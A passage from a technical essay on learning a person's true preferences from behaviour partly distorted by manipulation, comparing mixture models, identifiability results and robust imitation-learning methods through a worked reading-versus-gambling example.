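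A person who gambles under the influence of a drug may also gamble competently. If the learner starts by assuming that the person prefers reading, the best reliability for an evening on the drug is zero, and the model ignores that evening as intended. But the learner could also start by assuming a preference for gambling and ignore the sober evenings.

To compare the two, suppose each evening's reliability must be one or zero, and the learner picks the reward and reliabilities that make the record most likely. Compared with random choice, a preference for reading raises the log-likelihood by about 2.1 for each sober evening, and a preference for gambling raises it by about 5.0 for each manipulated one. The gambling preference therefore fits better once ε exceeds 2.1/(2.1 + 5.0), or about 0.30. A prior against low reliability raises this threshold. If the prior is strong enough that the learner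 never ignores an evening, the method becomes the pooled fit, which reverses at ε = 0.4.

Other methods estimate the amount of noise without allowing for a second goal. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that accuracy was sensitive to the choice of a fixed noise level and inferred the level from the data instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates a reward together with a rationality that varies with the context, which requires an extra condition to tell the two apart.

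*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) extended reliability to negative values. Its method learns one reward from several experts' comparisons, along with a trust value β for each expert that replaces 1/σ in the Bradley-Terry formula. An expert with β near zero answers at random, and one with a negative β tends to prefer the worse trajectory. The method inverts the answers of an expert with negative β, which can be as informative as a reliable expert's.

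If each evening counts as an expert, signed trust fits the evening example exactly, because with only two options the manipulated difference of −2.944 is −2.12 times the sober difference. With more options, one number per evening is usually too crude. A drug that makes gambling more attractive probably doesn't reverse a person's preference for hot meals over cold ones, but negative trust in the whole evening would treat every choice of a hot meal as evidence that the person prefers cold ones. Representing such a person requires a second reward.

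### A separate reward for each group

In a mixture model, each episode belongs to one of several hidden groups, and each group has its own reward. If ψ_j is the share of episodes in group j and r_j is its reward, the probability of an episode τ is

P(τ) = Σ_j ψ_j P(τ | r_j)

A mixture model with two groups is the contamination model with the added requirement that manipulated behaviour follow some reward. We can then learn from manipulated episodes what the manipulation does, instead of only trying to discard them.

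Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, fitted this model to demonstrations with EM. The E-step uses the current rewards and shares to calculate the probability that episode i belongs to group j:

c_ij = ψ_j P(τ_i | r_j) / Σ_k ψ_k P(τ_i | r_k)

The M-step sets each share ψ_j to the average of c_ij over all episodes and refits each reward r_j to the episodes, weighted by c_ij. An episode that almost certainly belongs to another group therefore has almost no effect on r_j. A full refit in every round would be slow because the learner must work out the best behaviour for each candidate reward. Rajasekaran and colleagues instead took one small step towards a better fit in each round, and proved that the method still converges, though possibly to a local optimum.

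They also developed a nonparametric version that determines the number of groups using a rule called the Chinese restaurant process. An episode's prior probability of joining an existing group is proportional to the group's size. Its prior probability of starting a new group is c/(n + c), where n is the number of episodes and c is a preset constant. They used c = 3, which gives a new group a probability of about 6 per cent with 50 demonstrations. The model then adjusts these probabilities according to how well the episode fits each group's reward.

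A simulated driving experiment used 25 demonstrations of an aggressive driver who cut in front of other cars and 25 of an evasive driver who kept away from them. A single reward fitted to all 50 produced a driver who was neither aggressive nor evasive. EM with the correct number of groups often got stuck with all the demonstrations in one group. The nonparametric version avoided this and settled on the two correct groups in fewer than 20 iterations.

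In a more realistic simulator, again with 25 demonstrations of each style, the method found five groups, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations. The two largest matched the evasive and aggressive styles. The other ten demonstrations fitted neither style, which Rajasekaran and colleagues attributed to how they had generated the data. The method separated these ten without a preset trimming share, but it found more groups than there were driving styles.

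Recent work applies mixtures to preference data for language models. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley-Terry models with weights that depend on the prompt. In the example of a person's evenings, such weights could let the model treat manipulation as more likely in some situations, such as after payday. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that use EM-style procedures to infer hidden types of people and train a separate policy for each type. These methods are usually meant to serve people with different preferences, so they don't need to identify which group's preferences are genuine.

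### How many choices an evening must contain

EM returns groups even when the data do not determine them. Suppose 70 per cent of evenings are manipulated, and each evening contains only one choice. The only information in the record is then the share of choices for reading, which is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275. Infinitely many pairs of groups would produce the same share. *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) gives a simple example with two groups of equal size, where raising the probability in one group and lowering it by the same amount in the other leaves the data distribution unchanged.

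Anonymous preference data have the same problem if each person answers only once. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out that an even split between two options could come from people who all answer at random or from two camps with firm, opposing views. They prove that one answer per person can't distinguish these cases but two can, because when disagreement is persistent, a person's answers agree with each other more often than with a stranger's.

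The same test works on evenings with two choices. In the example, two choices from different evenings differ 40 per cent of the time, while two from the same evening differ only 16 per cent. The rates would be equal if all evenings were alike, so the person's condition must vary from evening to evening.

Two choices per evening still don't determine the two reading probabilities. The same record would arise if the person never read on 61 per cent of evenings and read with probability 0.70 on the others, or if they always read on 18 per cent of evenings and read with probability 0.11 on the others.

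Two groups require at least three choices per evening. An evening of N choices has N + 1 possible counts of reading, and the frequencies of these counts must add up to one, so only N of them are independent. A mixture of m groups has m reading probabilities and m − 1 independent shares, or 2m − 1 unknowns. N must therefore be at least 2m − 1, and *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) credits Teicher with proving that 2m − 1 choices are also sufficient.

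With three choices, a short calculation recovers the groups. Let m₁ be the probability that a choice is for reading, and let m₂ and m₃ be the probabilities that two or three choices from the same evening are all for reading. In the example these are 0.275, 0.1938 and 0.1537. The two reading probabilities are the solutions of

x² − Ax + B = 0, where A = (m₃ − m₁m₂)/(m₂ − m₁²) and B = Am₁ − m₂

Here A = 0.85 and B = 0.04, so the solutions are 0.8 and 0.05. The share of evenings with the higher probability is (0.275 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 0.3. Blischke (1962) studied estimators of this type in *Moment Estimators for the Parameters of a Mixture of Two Binomial Distributions*.

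The same minimum applies to other kinds of behaviour. In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) proved that 2m − 1 observations per episode are enough to identify m conditions, whatever form the observations take, and that 2m − 2 are sometimes too few. If a person's evenings can be sober, drugged or pressured, we would need to observe at least five choices per evening to identify all three conditions. Ten choices are enough for up to five conditions.

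*Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) showed that fewer observations suffice when the groups differ in more ways. Four groups would need three observations instead of seven if none of their distributions could be written as a combination of the others, which requires at least four possible outcomes per choice. Two groups would still need three observations. An evening can also contain different kinds of choice, such as whether to read or gamble and then whether to save or spend. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) proves that enough such choices identify the groups except in unusual cases.

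These results assume that choices are independent once the condition is known. If choices on sober evenings also vary with tiredness or mood, a two-group model is only an approximation, and a method that chooses the number of groups may split the sober evenings into several groups.

### EM when seventy per cent of evenings are manipulated

With ten choices per evening, EM can find both rewards even though most evenings are manipulated. The table shows its progress on a very large record with ε = 0.7. EM starts with two groups of equal size, A and B, and a rough guess that reading is slightly more common in A.

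| Round | Reading probability, group A | Reading probability, group B | Share of evenings in group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.079 | 0.287 |
| 2 | 0.801 | 0.050 | 0.299 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.300 |

In the first E-step, an evening with eight choices of reading gets a 0.92 probability of belonging to group A, and an evening with one gets 0.04. These probabilities are already enough to separate the groups. By the third round, the estimated probabilities of choosing reading are correct to three decimal places, and the Bradley-Terry model converts them into reward differences of 1.386 and −2.944.

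On the same record, the pooled fit gives a reward difference of −0.97, and the median evening contains only one choice of reading. The mixture recovers the sober reward because it can fit different rewards to different evenings.

The result depends on the starting point, however. If both groups start with the same reading probability, every evening is equally likely to belong to either group. After one round, both probabilities move to 0.275, the pooled fit, and stay there.

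### Why the choices can't name the sober group

EM finds the sober reward but does not identify it as sober. The table is equally consistent with a reader who was manipulated on 70 per cent of evenings and a gambler who was manipulated on the other 30 per cent.

Let r be the sober reward and r′ the manipulated one. The probability of an episode is

(1 − ε) P(τ | r) + ε P(τ | r′)

Swapping r and r′ and replacing ε with 1 − ε only changes the order of the two terms. Every possible episode keeps the same probability, so the two explanations have the same likelihood on any record. More or longer evenings can make the estimates of both rewards more precise, but they can't show which reward is the sober one.

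The two explanations make the data equally likely, so Bayesian inference leaves their relative odds unchanged and does not remove the problem. If a learner starts with odds of nine to one that the person is a gambler talked into reading rather than a reader talked into gambling, the odds will still be nine to one after a million evenings, even if the person is really a reader.

The usual solution is to call the larger group sober. With ten choices per evening and unlimited data, a mixture model that uses this rule recovers the sober difference of 1.386 at every contaminated fraction below one half. By comparison, at ε = 0.45 the pooled fit and trimming already assign gambling the higher reward, and the median gives a reward difference of only 0.41. Just above one half, the mixture model's estimate jumps to −2.944. The model itself works equally well on both sides of one half, so the limit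 comes entirely from the assumption that most evenings are sober.

The rule gives no result for two groups of equal size, such as the 25 aggressive and 25 evasive drivers. A second group may also arise without manipulation. Rajasekaran and colleagues note that separate groups may indicate a feature missing from the reward. If the person gambles only when a friend visits, a single reward that includes the friend's company might explain the person's behavior on every evening.

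Signed trust has a similar ambiguity, since flipping the signs of the reward and all the trust values leaves every predicted answer unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting all experts with equal trust and the reward at zero. The first update is then roughly a pooled fit, which moves the reward towards the majority's view. Experts who agree with that view gain trust, and the method begins to invert the answers of those who oppose it.

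They tested this with 200 simulated runs for each combination of experts. The method found the correct direction in every run with three reliable experts and one adversarial expert, and the wrong direction in every run with one reliable expert and three adversarial ones. The result also depended on the starting point. When the reward started from large random values instead, the method found the correct direction in 36 per cent of runs with a reliable majority and 62.5 per cent of runs with an adversarial majority.

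In another simulation with ten experts, the method was right about 99 per cent of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. Experts who answered at random had little effect, because random answers don't support a rival reward. Four reliable experts out of ten can therefore be enough if most of the others answer at random.

One can also assume that every source of feedback stays close to the truth. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, let each of M sources follow its own slightly wrong reward over K comparisons. The total difference between any source's choice probabilities and the ideal ones is at most ω. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the best achievable total loss is √(K/M) + ω.

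With 10,000 comparisons and four sources, the first term is 50. If each source is off by 0.05 on every comparison, the second term is 500. Using sixteen sources would halve the first term but not change the second. Strong manipulation violates the assumption that ω is small. A manipulated evening shifts the probability of reading by 0.75, so a source that was always manipulated would have a total deviation of 0.75 times the number of comparisons.

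A model can also avoid the ambiguity by giving its hidden parts different roles. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) recovers a person's ranking of three options from how adding the third changes the relative probabilities of choosing the other two. This works only if people choose as the two-system model assumes.

A natural assumption about manipulation concerns its direction. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) solves a similar problem for a language model that classifies the same item several times. Swapping the names of the two classes leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the paper assumes that the false-positive and false-negative rates sum to less than one, which can be true under only one of the two namings.

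In the evening example, the equivalent assumption is that manipulation always makes reading less likely. The learner would then correctly choose the group with a reading probability of 0.8, even though it contains only 30 per cent of the evenings. But it would choose the wrong group for a gambler whom someone had talked into reading, and it could not detect the mistake from the choices alone. With a few evenings known to be sober, the learner could identify the right group in either case.

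## Learning from imperfect demonstrations and the information it relies on

Even a few demonstrations known to be uncontaminated may be hard to obtain, and research on imitation learning has tried several other kinds of information. Imitation learning trains a system to copy demonstrated behaviour, often without inferring the reward behind it. Demonstrators of mixed quality are an old problem in imitation learning, and the data follow the same contamination formula, with a share 1 − ε of the behaviour coming from an expert and a share ε from someone worse. Some methods assume only that experts are the majority, while others need scores, rankings or a record of who gave each demonstration.

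### Low skill and manipulation

Researchers designed these methods for demonstrators with low skill. A poor driver and a good driver want to reach the same destination, so anyone who knows the destination can tell which did better. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) defines a non-expert as a demonstrator whose behaviour earns less true reward on average than the expert's. If the true reward is the sober one, a manipulated episode meets this definition, but it may not look unskilled.

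In the evening example, a sober person picks the option they value more 80 per cent of the time, and a manipulated person does so 95 per cent of the time. The table gives each kind of evening's average score, on a scale from the worst possible evening (0) to the best (100).

| | Judged by the sober reward | Judged by the manipulated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sober evening | 80 | 20 |
| Manipulated evening | 5 | 95 |

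Each kind of evening scores best by its own standard, and the manipulated kind comes closer to a perfect score. A judge who looks for skill without knowing what the person wants could easily prefer the manipulated evenings.

### Why density matching copies the blend

Many imitation methods use density matching, which trains a policy until it visits the same situations and takes the same actions as often as the demonstrators did. The best-known example is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, and rewards the policy for behaviour that the classifier misclassifies as a demonstration. Training ends when the classifier can no longer distinguish the two.

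If the demonstrations are contaminated, the policy matches the contaminated data. Tangkaratt and colleagues show that the result is a blend. In state s it is

π(a | s) = w(s) π_E(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) π_N(a | s)

where π_E is the expert's policy, π_N is the non-expert's, and w(s) is the share of the data in that state that came from the expert. The evening example has only one state, so w = 1 − ε and the policy reads with probability 0.8 − 0.75ε. This is the pooled fit again, and it favours gambling once ε exceeds 0.4.

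### RIL-Co and the lemma behind it

Tangkaratt and colleagues developed RIL-Co to recover the expert from such data without labels. It changes the classifier's loss and the behaviour it compares with the demonstrations.

The loss ℓ must be symmetric, meaning that ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) equals a constant c for every g, where g is the classifier's score for a piece of behaviour, positive for "expert" and negative for "non-expert". The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^g) is symmetric because its two terms always add up to 1. The usual logistic loss is not, since its terms add up to 1.39 at g = 0 and 3.10 at g = 3.

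The comparison sample mixes non-expert behaviour, with weight λ, and the policy's own behaviour, with weight 1 − λ. Tangkaratt and colleagues assume that a share κ of the policy's behaviour matches the expert and the remaining 1 − κ matches the non-experts. κ is near zero for an untrained policy and equals 1 for a policy that has fully learned the expert's behaviour.

Expert behaviour therefore makes up 1 − ε of the demonstrations and κ(1 − λ) of the comparison sample. Behaviour that is equally common in both adds the same constant to a symmetric loss whatever the classifier does, so only the surplus on each side affects training. The lemma follows:

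contaminated risk = [(1 − ε) − κ(1 − λ)] × clean risk + constant

The clean risk is a classifier's average loss when separating pure expert data from pure non-expert data. If the factor in square brackets is positive, the classifier that minimises the contaminated risk also minimises the clean risk, and the policy earns more reward for behaving more like the expert.

Tangkaratt and colleagues set λ to one half, the smallest value that keeps the factor positive throughout training whenever experts are the majority. For a fully trained policy the factor is then

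(1 − ε) − ½ = ½ − ε

If experts are a minority, this is negative. The classifier with the lowest contaminated risk then has the highest clean risk, so it labels expert behaviour as non-expert, and training pushes the policy away from the expert. The sign changes late in training. With ε = 0.6 the factor is 0.4 − κ/2, so the policy would improve until 80 per cent of its behaviour matched the expert, after which further progress would lower its reward.

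This calculation assumes the learner has genuine samples of non-expert behaviour. RIL-Co has none, so it uses demonstrations that a classifier has marked as non-expert. A classifier that learns from its own labels tends to become more confident in its mistakes. RIL-Co therefore splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a classifier on each. In every round, each classifier scores 640 samples from its own half and passes the 128 it most confidently marks as non-expert to the other classifier for training. Tangkaratt and colleagues call this co-pseudo-labelling.

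It makes the method more vulnerable to a manipulated majority. The proof doesn't rely on experts earning more reward, so it also holds if "expert" and "non-expert" are swapped. Suppose most episodes are manipulated and the classifiers initially mark sober behaviour as non-expert. The factor is then ε − κ′/2, where κ′ is the share of the policy's behaviour that matches the manipulated episodes. When ε is above one half, the factor is always positive, and training leads all the way to the manipulated policy.

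### RIL-Co on simulated robots

The tests used four simulated robots that had to learn to move forward. For each one, Tangkaratt and colleagues trained a policy with the true reward and saved six versions of it during training. The best version supplied 10,000 expert samples, and the other five supplied up to 7,500 non-expert ones. On the four-legged Ant robot, the best version scored 3,500 and the others scored between 0 and 1,400.

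At nominal noise rates of 0 and 0.1, RIL-Co did about as well as the best existing methods, although GAIL tended to beat it on clean data. At 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 it did best, while the other methods did worse as the noise increased. The actual rate at the 0.4 setting was about 0.43, because it mixed 7,500 non-expert samples with 10,000 expert ones. Versions of RIL-Co with a logistic loss or a single classifier did worse, so both its loss and its use of two classifiers contributed to its performance.

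None of these data sets had an expert minority. The non-expert data also came from five policies at different stages of learning, so they were more scattered than the behaviour of a person whom a drug affects the same way each time.

### Median-of-means behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is simpler than density matching. It fits a policy that makes the demonstrated actions as likely as possible, without trying the policy out in the environment. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) makes behaviour cloning robust using median of means. The method divides the demonstrations at random into batches of b samples, computes the average loss in each batch, and updates the policy using the batch with the median loss. In the full version, the median is taken over the difference in loss between two policies, one chosen to minimise that median and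 the other to maximise it.

Most batches must be free of corruption. Liu and colleagues require the number of samples per batch, b, to be at most 1/(3ε), which leaves at least two thirds of the batches clean even if every corrupted sample falls into a different batch. They state the method for any ε below one half, but a batch needs at least one sample, so this condition can hold only up to ε = 1/3.

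Their theorem bounds how far the learned policy's total reward falls short of the expert's. Part of the bound shrinks with more data, but part stays on the order of √ε, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this multiplier is 10,000, while the largest possible total reward is 100. As with the trimming bounds, the theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales than for estimating its size.

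The experiments were more encouraging. Liu and colleagues took 60,000 samples from an expert policy on each of four simulated robots and replaced the actions in 0 to 20 per cent of them with extreme or random values. At every level of corruption, their method did nearly as well as ordinary cloning did on clean data, whereas ordinary cloning on the corrupted data failed badly. With 15 per cent corruption, ordinary cloning still failed when the sample was increased from 5,000 to 80,000.

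A robot's expert policy is far more consistent than a person choosing between reading and gambling. With ε = 0.1, the condition allows batches of three choices. The median batch in the evening example then contains two choices of reading, so the method gives a reading probability of 2/3 and a reward difference of 0.69. The pooled fit's 0.97 is closer to the sober value of 1.39. With ε = 0.2, each batch can hold only one choice. The median choice is reading, so the estimated probability of reading is 1.

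This problem arises because the random batches mix choices from different evenings. If each batch were one whole evening, the method would give the same answer as the median over evenings, which favours reading until nearly half the evenings are manipulated. Liu and colleagues corrupted individual samples at random, so their tests don't show how the method handles episodes manipulated as a whole.

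### Confidence scores

A learner can do without an expert majority if someone scores part of the data. In the method of Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, a confidence score r(x) is the probability that a piece of behaviour x came from the expert. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of expert behaviour is

p_E(x) = r(x) p(x) / (1 − ε)

where p(x) is the distribution of all the data. The average score estimates 1 − ε, so the learner doesn't need to know the contaminated fraction in advance.

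Wu and colleagues built two methods on this. 2IWIL trains a classifier on the scored data, uses it to predict scores for the rest, and runs GAIL with each piece of behaviour weighted by its score. Errors in the predicted scores carry over into the policy. IC-GAIL mixes the policy's behaviour with non-expert behaviour in the proportions found in the data, and trains the policy until this mixture matches the demonstrations, without predicting scores. If the non-expert parts of the mixture and the demonstrations are the same, the policy must match the expert.

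Wu and colleagues tested both methods, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, on simulated robots with equal amounts of data from an expert policy and two weaker ones, so ε was about two thirds. Only 20 per cent of the data had scores, which came from a classifier trained in advance rather than from human judges. Both methods clearly beat GAIL on the same demonstrations, and IC-GAIL came close to the expert on four tasks, though it learned more slowly than 2IWIL. In a further test on the Ant robot, both methods still performed well when random noise was added to the scores. Wu and colleagues did not test scores that were wrong in a consistent direction.

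The evening example shows why direction matters. Suppose 70 per cent of evenings are manipulated. A judge who knows the sober reward then scores each choice. The correct score is 0.3 × 0.8/0.275 = 0.87 for reading and 0.3 × 0.2/0.725 = 0.08 for gambling. Weighting the choices by these scores gives a reading probability of 0.8, the sober value.

If the person does the scoring while manipulated and treats gambling as their real preference, the scores become 0.13 for reading and 0.92 for gambling, and the weighted reading probability is 0.05. The method is as precise as before, but it recovers the manipulated reward. If the person instead scores each choice on a random evening, so that 70 per cent of the scores come from the manipulated state, the weighted reading probability is 0.17, which still strongly favours gambling.

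Wu and colleagues argue that scoring demonstrations is easier than giving them, because a basketball fan can judge a game without being able to play well. But the fan knows what the players are trying to do. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) explicitly relies on a known goal when it compares its method with those of Wu and colleagues, because it uses each demonstrator's normalised reward as the confidence score. An outsider watching someone gamble has no such reward to use. The gambler is the natural person to give the scores, but they are then only as reliable as the gambler's state of mind at the time.

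Scoring also takes work. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that a human expert has to watch several demonstrations to grade their relative quality.

### Rankings, given or generated

Ranking demonstrations requires less of a judge than scoring them, because the judge only has to say which of two is better. Tangkaratt and colleagues describe methods, published by Daniel Brown and his co-authors in 2019 and 2020, that require demonstrations ranked by relative performance. A learner can treat each ranked pair as a comparison between two trajectories and fit a reward with the Bradley-Terry model.

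A learner can infer the right preference from a sober ranking even if every demonstration is manipulated. On 60 per cent of manipulated evenings the person never reads, and on 32 per cent they read once. If a sober judge ranks the evenings with one choice of reading above those with none, the learner can infer that reading is better, although no evening in the record is a good example. It can then recommend behaviour it has never seen. Scores don't make this possible, because they only reweight what people did.

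If the person ranks the evenings while manipulated, the order reverses and so does the learned reward. If only some of the rankings come from the manipulated state, those rankings are contaminated comparisons. Assuming the person ranks consistently within each state, the fitted preference reverses once more than half of the rankings are manipulated. The learner therefore still needs a sober majority, now among the rankings instead of the demonstrations, and it benefits only if sober judgements are easier to obtain than sober behaviour.

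A learner can also generate a ranking without a judge. It clones the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the cloned policy, and assumes that the noisier versions are worse. This assumption is reasonable when the demonstrators are better than random. In the evening example with ε = 0.7, the cloned policy reads 27.5 per cent of the time, and noise raises this towards 50 per cent. Because the noisier versions read more, the learner concludes that reading is bad. The generated ranking reverses at ε = 0.4, as the pooled fit does, because it contains no information beyond the demonstrations.

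### Demonstrators with different shares of expert behaviour

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs neither an expert majority nor a large set of scores. The method assumes that the learner knows who gave each demonstration, and that all demonstrators mix the same two kinds of behaviour, expert and non-expert, in different proportions.

LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action, which helps separate actions typical of the better demonstrators from those typical of the worse ones. It scores the actions using an estimate of the share of each demonstrator's actions that are expert, re-estimates those shares by counting the actions that score above one half, and repeats. If the estimated shares are nearly equal, it starts again from new random values. A second stage trains a policy with the scores as its reward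 and keeps correcting the scores.

Pan and colleagues tested it on six simulated demonstrators, whose expert shares ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in one test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the other, so the contaminated fractions averaged 0.5 and 0.9. They also ran RIL-Co on the same data, at contamination levels its inventors had not tried. The table gives the average reward.

| Robot | ε | GAIL, all data | RIL-Co | LEOS-IL | GAIL, expert data only |
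|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.5 | 1,387 | 102 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Ant | 0.9 | 1,440 | 2 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.5 | 3,036 | 1,632 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.9 | 3,163 | 964 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Walker2d | 0.5 | 949 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 738 | 1,140 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

RIL-Co did badly without an expert majority, as the lemma suggests, but not always in the way the lemma predicts. On Ant, it scored far below the non-expert policy's 1,266, so it had not simply learned to copy the non-experts. Pan and colleagues attribute the failure partly to classifiers that grow overconfident and accumulate errors. On Walker2d, RIL-Co still beat GAIL.

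LEOS-IL came close to, and sometimes beat, a version of GAIL trained only on the expert data. However, its second stage keeps a preset share of the data as presumed expert behaviour, and Pan and colleagues set this to the true average share. On Ant with ε = 0.9, where the true share was 0.1, raising the setting to 0.15 lowered the reward from 5,932 to 3,663, and raising it to 0.2 lowered the reward to 1,757. Settings below 0.1 did little harm. The first stage can't reliably supply the right value, since in this test it estimated expert shares of 0.15 to 0.25 for demonstrators whose true shares were 0.05 to 0.15.

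For a single person, groups of evenings could replace demonstrators. Weekdays and weekends would work if manipulation were more common on one than on the other and the person's sober behaviour were the same on both. The method also assumes that some of the data almost certainly belong to one kind or the other, which is nearly true of whole evenings but not of single choices.

Even then, the method may separate the two kinds of behaviour without identifying which is the expert's. Swapping them changes every estimated share p to 1 − p, the same ambiguity that affects mixtures of rewards. Pan and colleagues resolve it by asking an expert to check a few labels. They used five queries in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well. Anyone can answer such a query about a walking robot by checking whether it falls over. In the evening example, the answer has to come from someone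 who judges by the sober reward, and a single answer given under manipulation would invert every label.

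## Why patterned manipulation defeats robust methods below one half

The harm that manipulation does depends on what people do under it as well as on how often it happens. Suppose that on a manipulated evening the person tosses a fair coin for every choice, instead of gambling 95 per cent of the time. The share of choices that go to reading is then

(1 − ε) × 0.8 + ε × 0.5 = 0.8 − 0.3ε

With nine evenings in ten manipulated, the probability of reading is still 0.53, so even the pooled fit ranks reading first. The fitted difference shrinks from 1.386 to 0.12, but a learner that knows ε can correct for this by recovering the original probability, (0.53 − 0.45)/0.1 = 0.8.

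With coin tosses, the learner does need more data. The share lies 0.3(1 − ε) above one half, and its chance error over n choices is about 0.5/√n. The learner needs about 11 choices at ε = 0 and about 1,100 at ε = 0.9 for the distance to be twice the chance error. The number grows as 1/(1 − ε)².

### Regression when most observations are bad

Linear regression can tolerate a similar majority of bad data under oblivious contamination. D'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, let an adversary add arbitrary errors to the outcomes of a fraction ε of n observations with d features each, but only before the features are drawn at random. They fit the weights with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors and in a straight line for large ones. The squared error of the fitted weights is then at most of the order

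d / ((1 − ε)² n)

This goes to zero as n grows, even if ε is 0.9 or 0.99.

The method works because the outliers' effects mostly cancel. Under the Huber loss, each outlier pulls the estimated weights with a limited force. The adversary chose the outliers without seeing the features, so these pulls point in random directions and their total is of order √n. The clean observations all pull towards the true weights, with a total force proportional to (1 − ε)n times the estimate's distance from the truth. The two forces balance at a distance of about 1/((1 − ε)√n), and squaring this gives the formula's dependence on ε and n.

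For normally distributed features, even repeated medians are enough. For each feature, the learner divides every outcome by that feature's value and uses the median ratio as the feature's weight. It then subtracts the predictions from the outcomes and repeats the step with fresh data.

Even so, D'Orsi and colleagues note that no method can make the error vanish if the clean share is below about √(d/n), which is 0.1 for d = 20 features and n = 2,000 observations. An earlier method, in *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019), works with n/log log n clean observations, or with only n/log n if a slightly larger error is acceptable. Taken literally, these figures allow 62 and 93 per cent of a million observations to be bad. According to *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, about d/(1 − ε) observations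 are enough if the clean data contain no noise, but with noise, as in human choices, the learner needs on the order of d/(1 − ε)².

These theorems apply to numerical outcomes and do not carry over directly to choices between options, although the coin-toss example behaves the same way. They also require that the adversary cannot see the features. If it can, the data determine a unique answer only when fewer than half of the observations are bad. The theorems further require that the errors are independent and balanced around zero, and that the information about each weight is spread over many observations. Manipulating only a small share of episodes can violate any of these conditions.

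### Manipulation concentrated in late evenings

Suppose that 25 of 100 evenings run late and that manipulation affects 20 of them, but none of the others. The contaminated fraction is 0.2, well below every threshold calculated so far for the evening example. On late evenings, however, the share of choices for reading is

(20 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.8) / 25 = 0.2

A learner might reasonably let the reward depend on the hour, because people often want different things when they are tired. It would then infer a reward difference of −1.386 on late evenings and +1.386 on the others. The person would appear to prefer reading until it gets late and gambling after that.

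No single choice in this record looks like an outlier. Under the fitted reward, late choices to gamble and early choices to read each have probability 0.8, while late choices to read and early choices to gamble each have probability 0.2. Even under the sober reward, a choice to gamble has too high a probability to meet the assumption that Fujisawa and colleagues make for Hölder-DPO.

Grouping the choices by evening makes the problem worse. The five sober evenings are now the outliers among the late evenings. If the learner trims the 20 evenings that fit worst, it drops all five, along with about 15 of the early evenings on which the person gambled most. The evenings it keeps have a log-likelihood of about −298, compared with −400 if it had dropped the manipulated evenings instead.

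| Method | Reward difference, early evenings | Reward difference, late evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit, same reward at all hours | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Pooled fit, separate rewards | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| Median over evenings, separate rewards | 1.39 | −2.20 |
| Trimming 20 evenings, separate rewards | 1.69 | −3.01 |

A learner that ignores the hour gets the order right, because the 75 early evenings outnumber the late ones. A mixture model whose two rewards ignore the hour would also recover the sober difference of 1.386, since 80 of the 100 evenings are sober. But neither could describe someone whose tastes really change late in the evening.

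If a mixture model's rewards can depend on the hour, the sober and manipulated labels can be swapped for the late evenings alone, so two explanations fit the data equally well. In one, the person always prefers reading and something manipulated them on 20 evenings. In the other, they prefer gambling late at night and someone talked them into reading on five. A learner that assumes manipulation is rare would choose the second explanation, which is wrong.

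More generally, the outcome depends on the fraction of episodes manipulated within each situation the reward can distinguish. If a situation makes up a share ρ of the episodes, manipulating a fraction ε = ρ/2 of all episodes can fill half of it. For the late evenings, this limit is 12.5 per cent of the record, which matches Davies and Gather's formula when a change of weight leaves three quarters of the data untouched. The pooled fit with separate rewards reverses even sooner, at ten manipulated late evenings out of 100. With twenty equally common situations, manipulating 2.5 per cent of the episodes would be enough to fill half of one situation.

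### States that only manipulated episodes reach

In the late-evening example, the record contains five sober late evenings. Manipulation can also lead a person into situations they would otherwise never enter, which leaves the learner with no sober behaviour there for comparison. Suppose the person visits a casino on five evenings out of 100, always under manipulation. Once inside, they choose to stay rather than leave 95 per cent of the time. The contaminated fraction is 0.05 overall and 1 inside the casino. A learner that keeps these evenings infers a preference of 2.94 for staying. If it discards them, it has no evidence of what the person wants there.

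D'Orsi and colleagues prove that no estimator can have a bounded error when too few observations carry information about a weight. Random contamination can cause this by chance. If only five observations involve a feature and ε is 0.9, all five are contaminated with probability 0.59. Manipulation that causes the visits involving the feature can do the same at any ε, without relying on chance.

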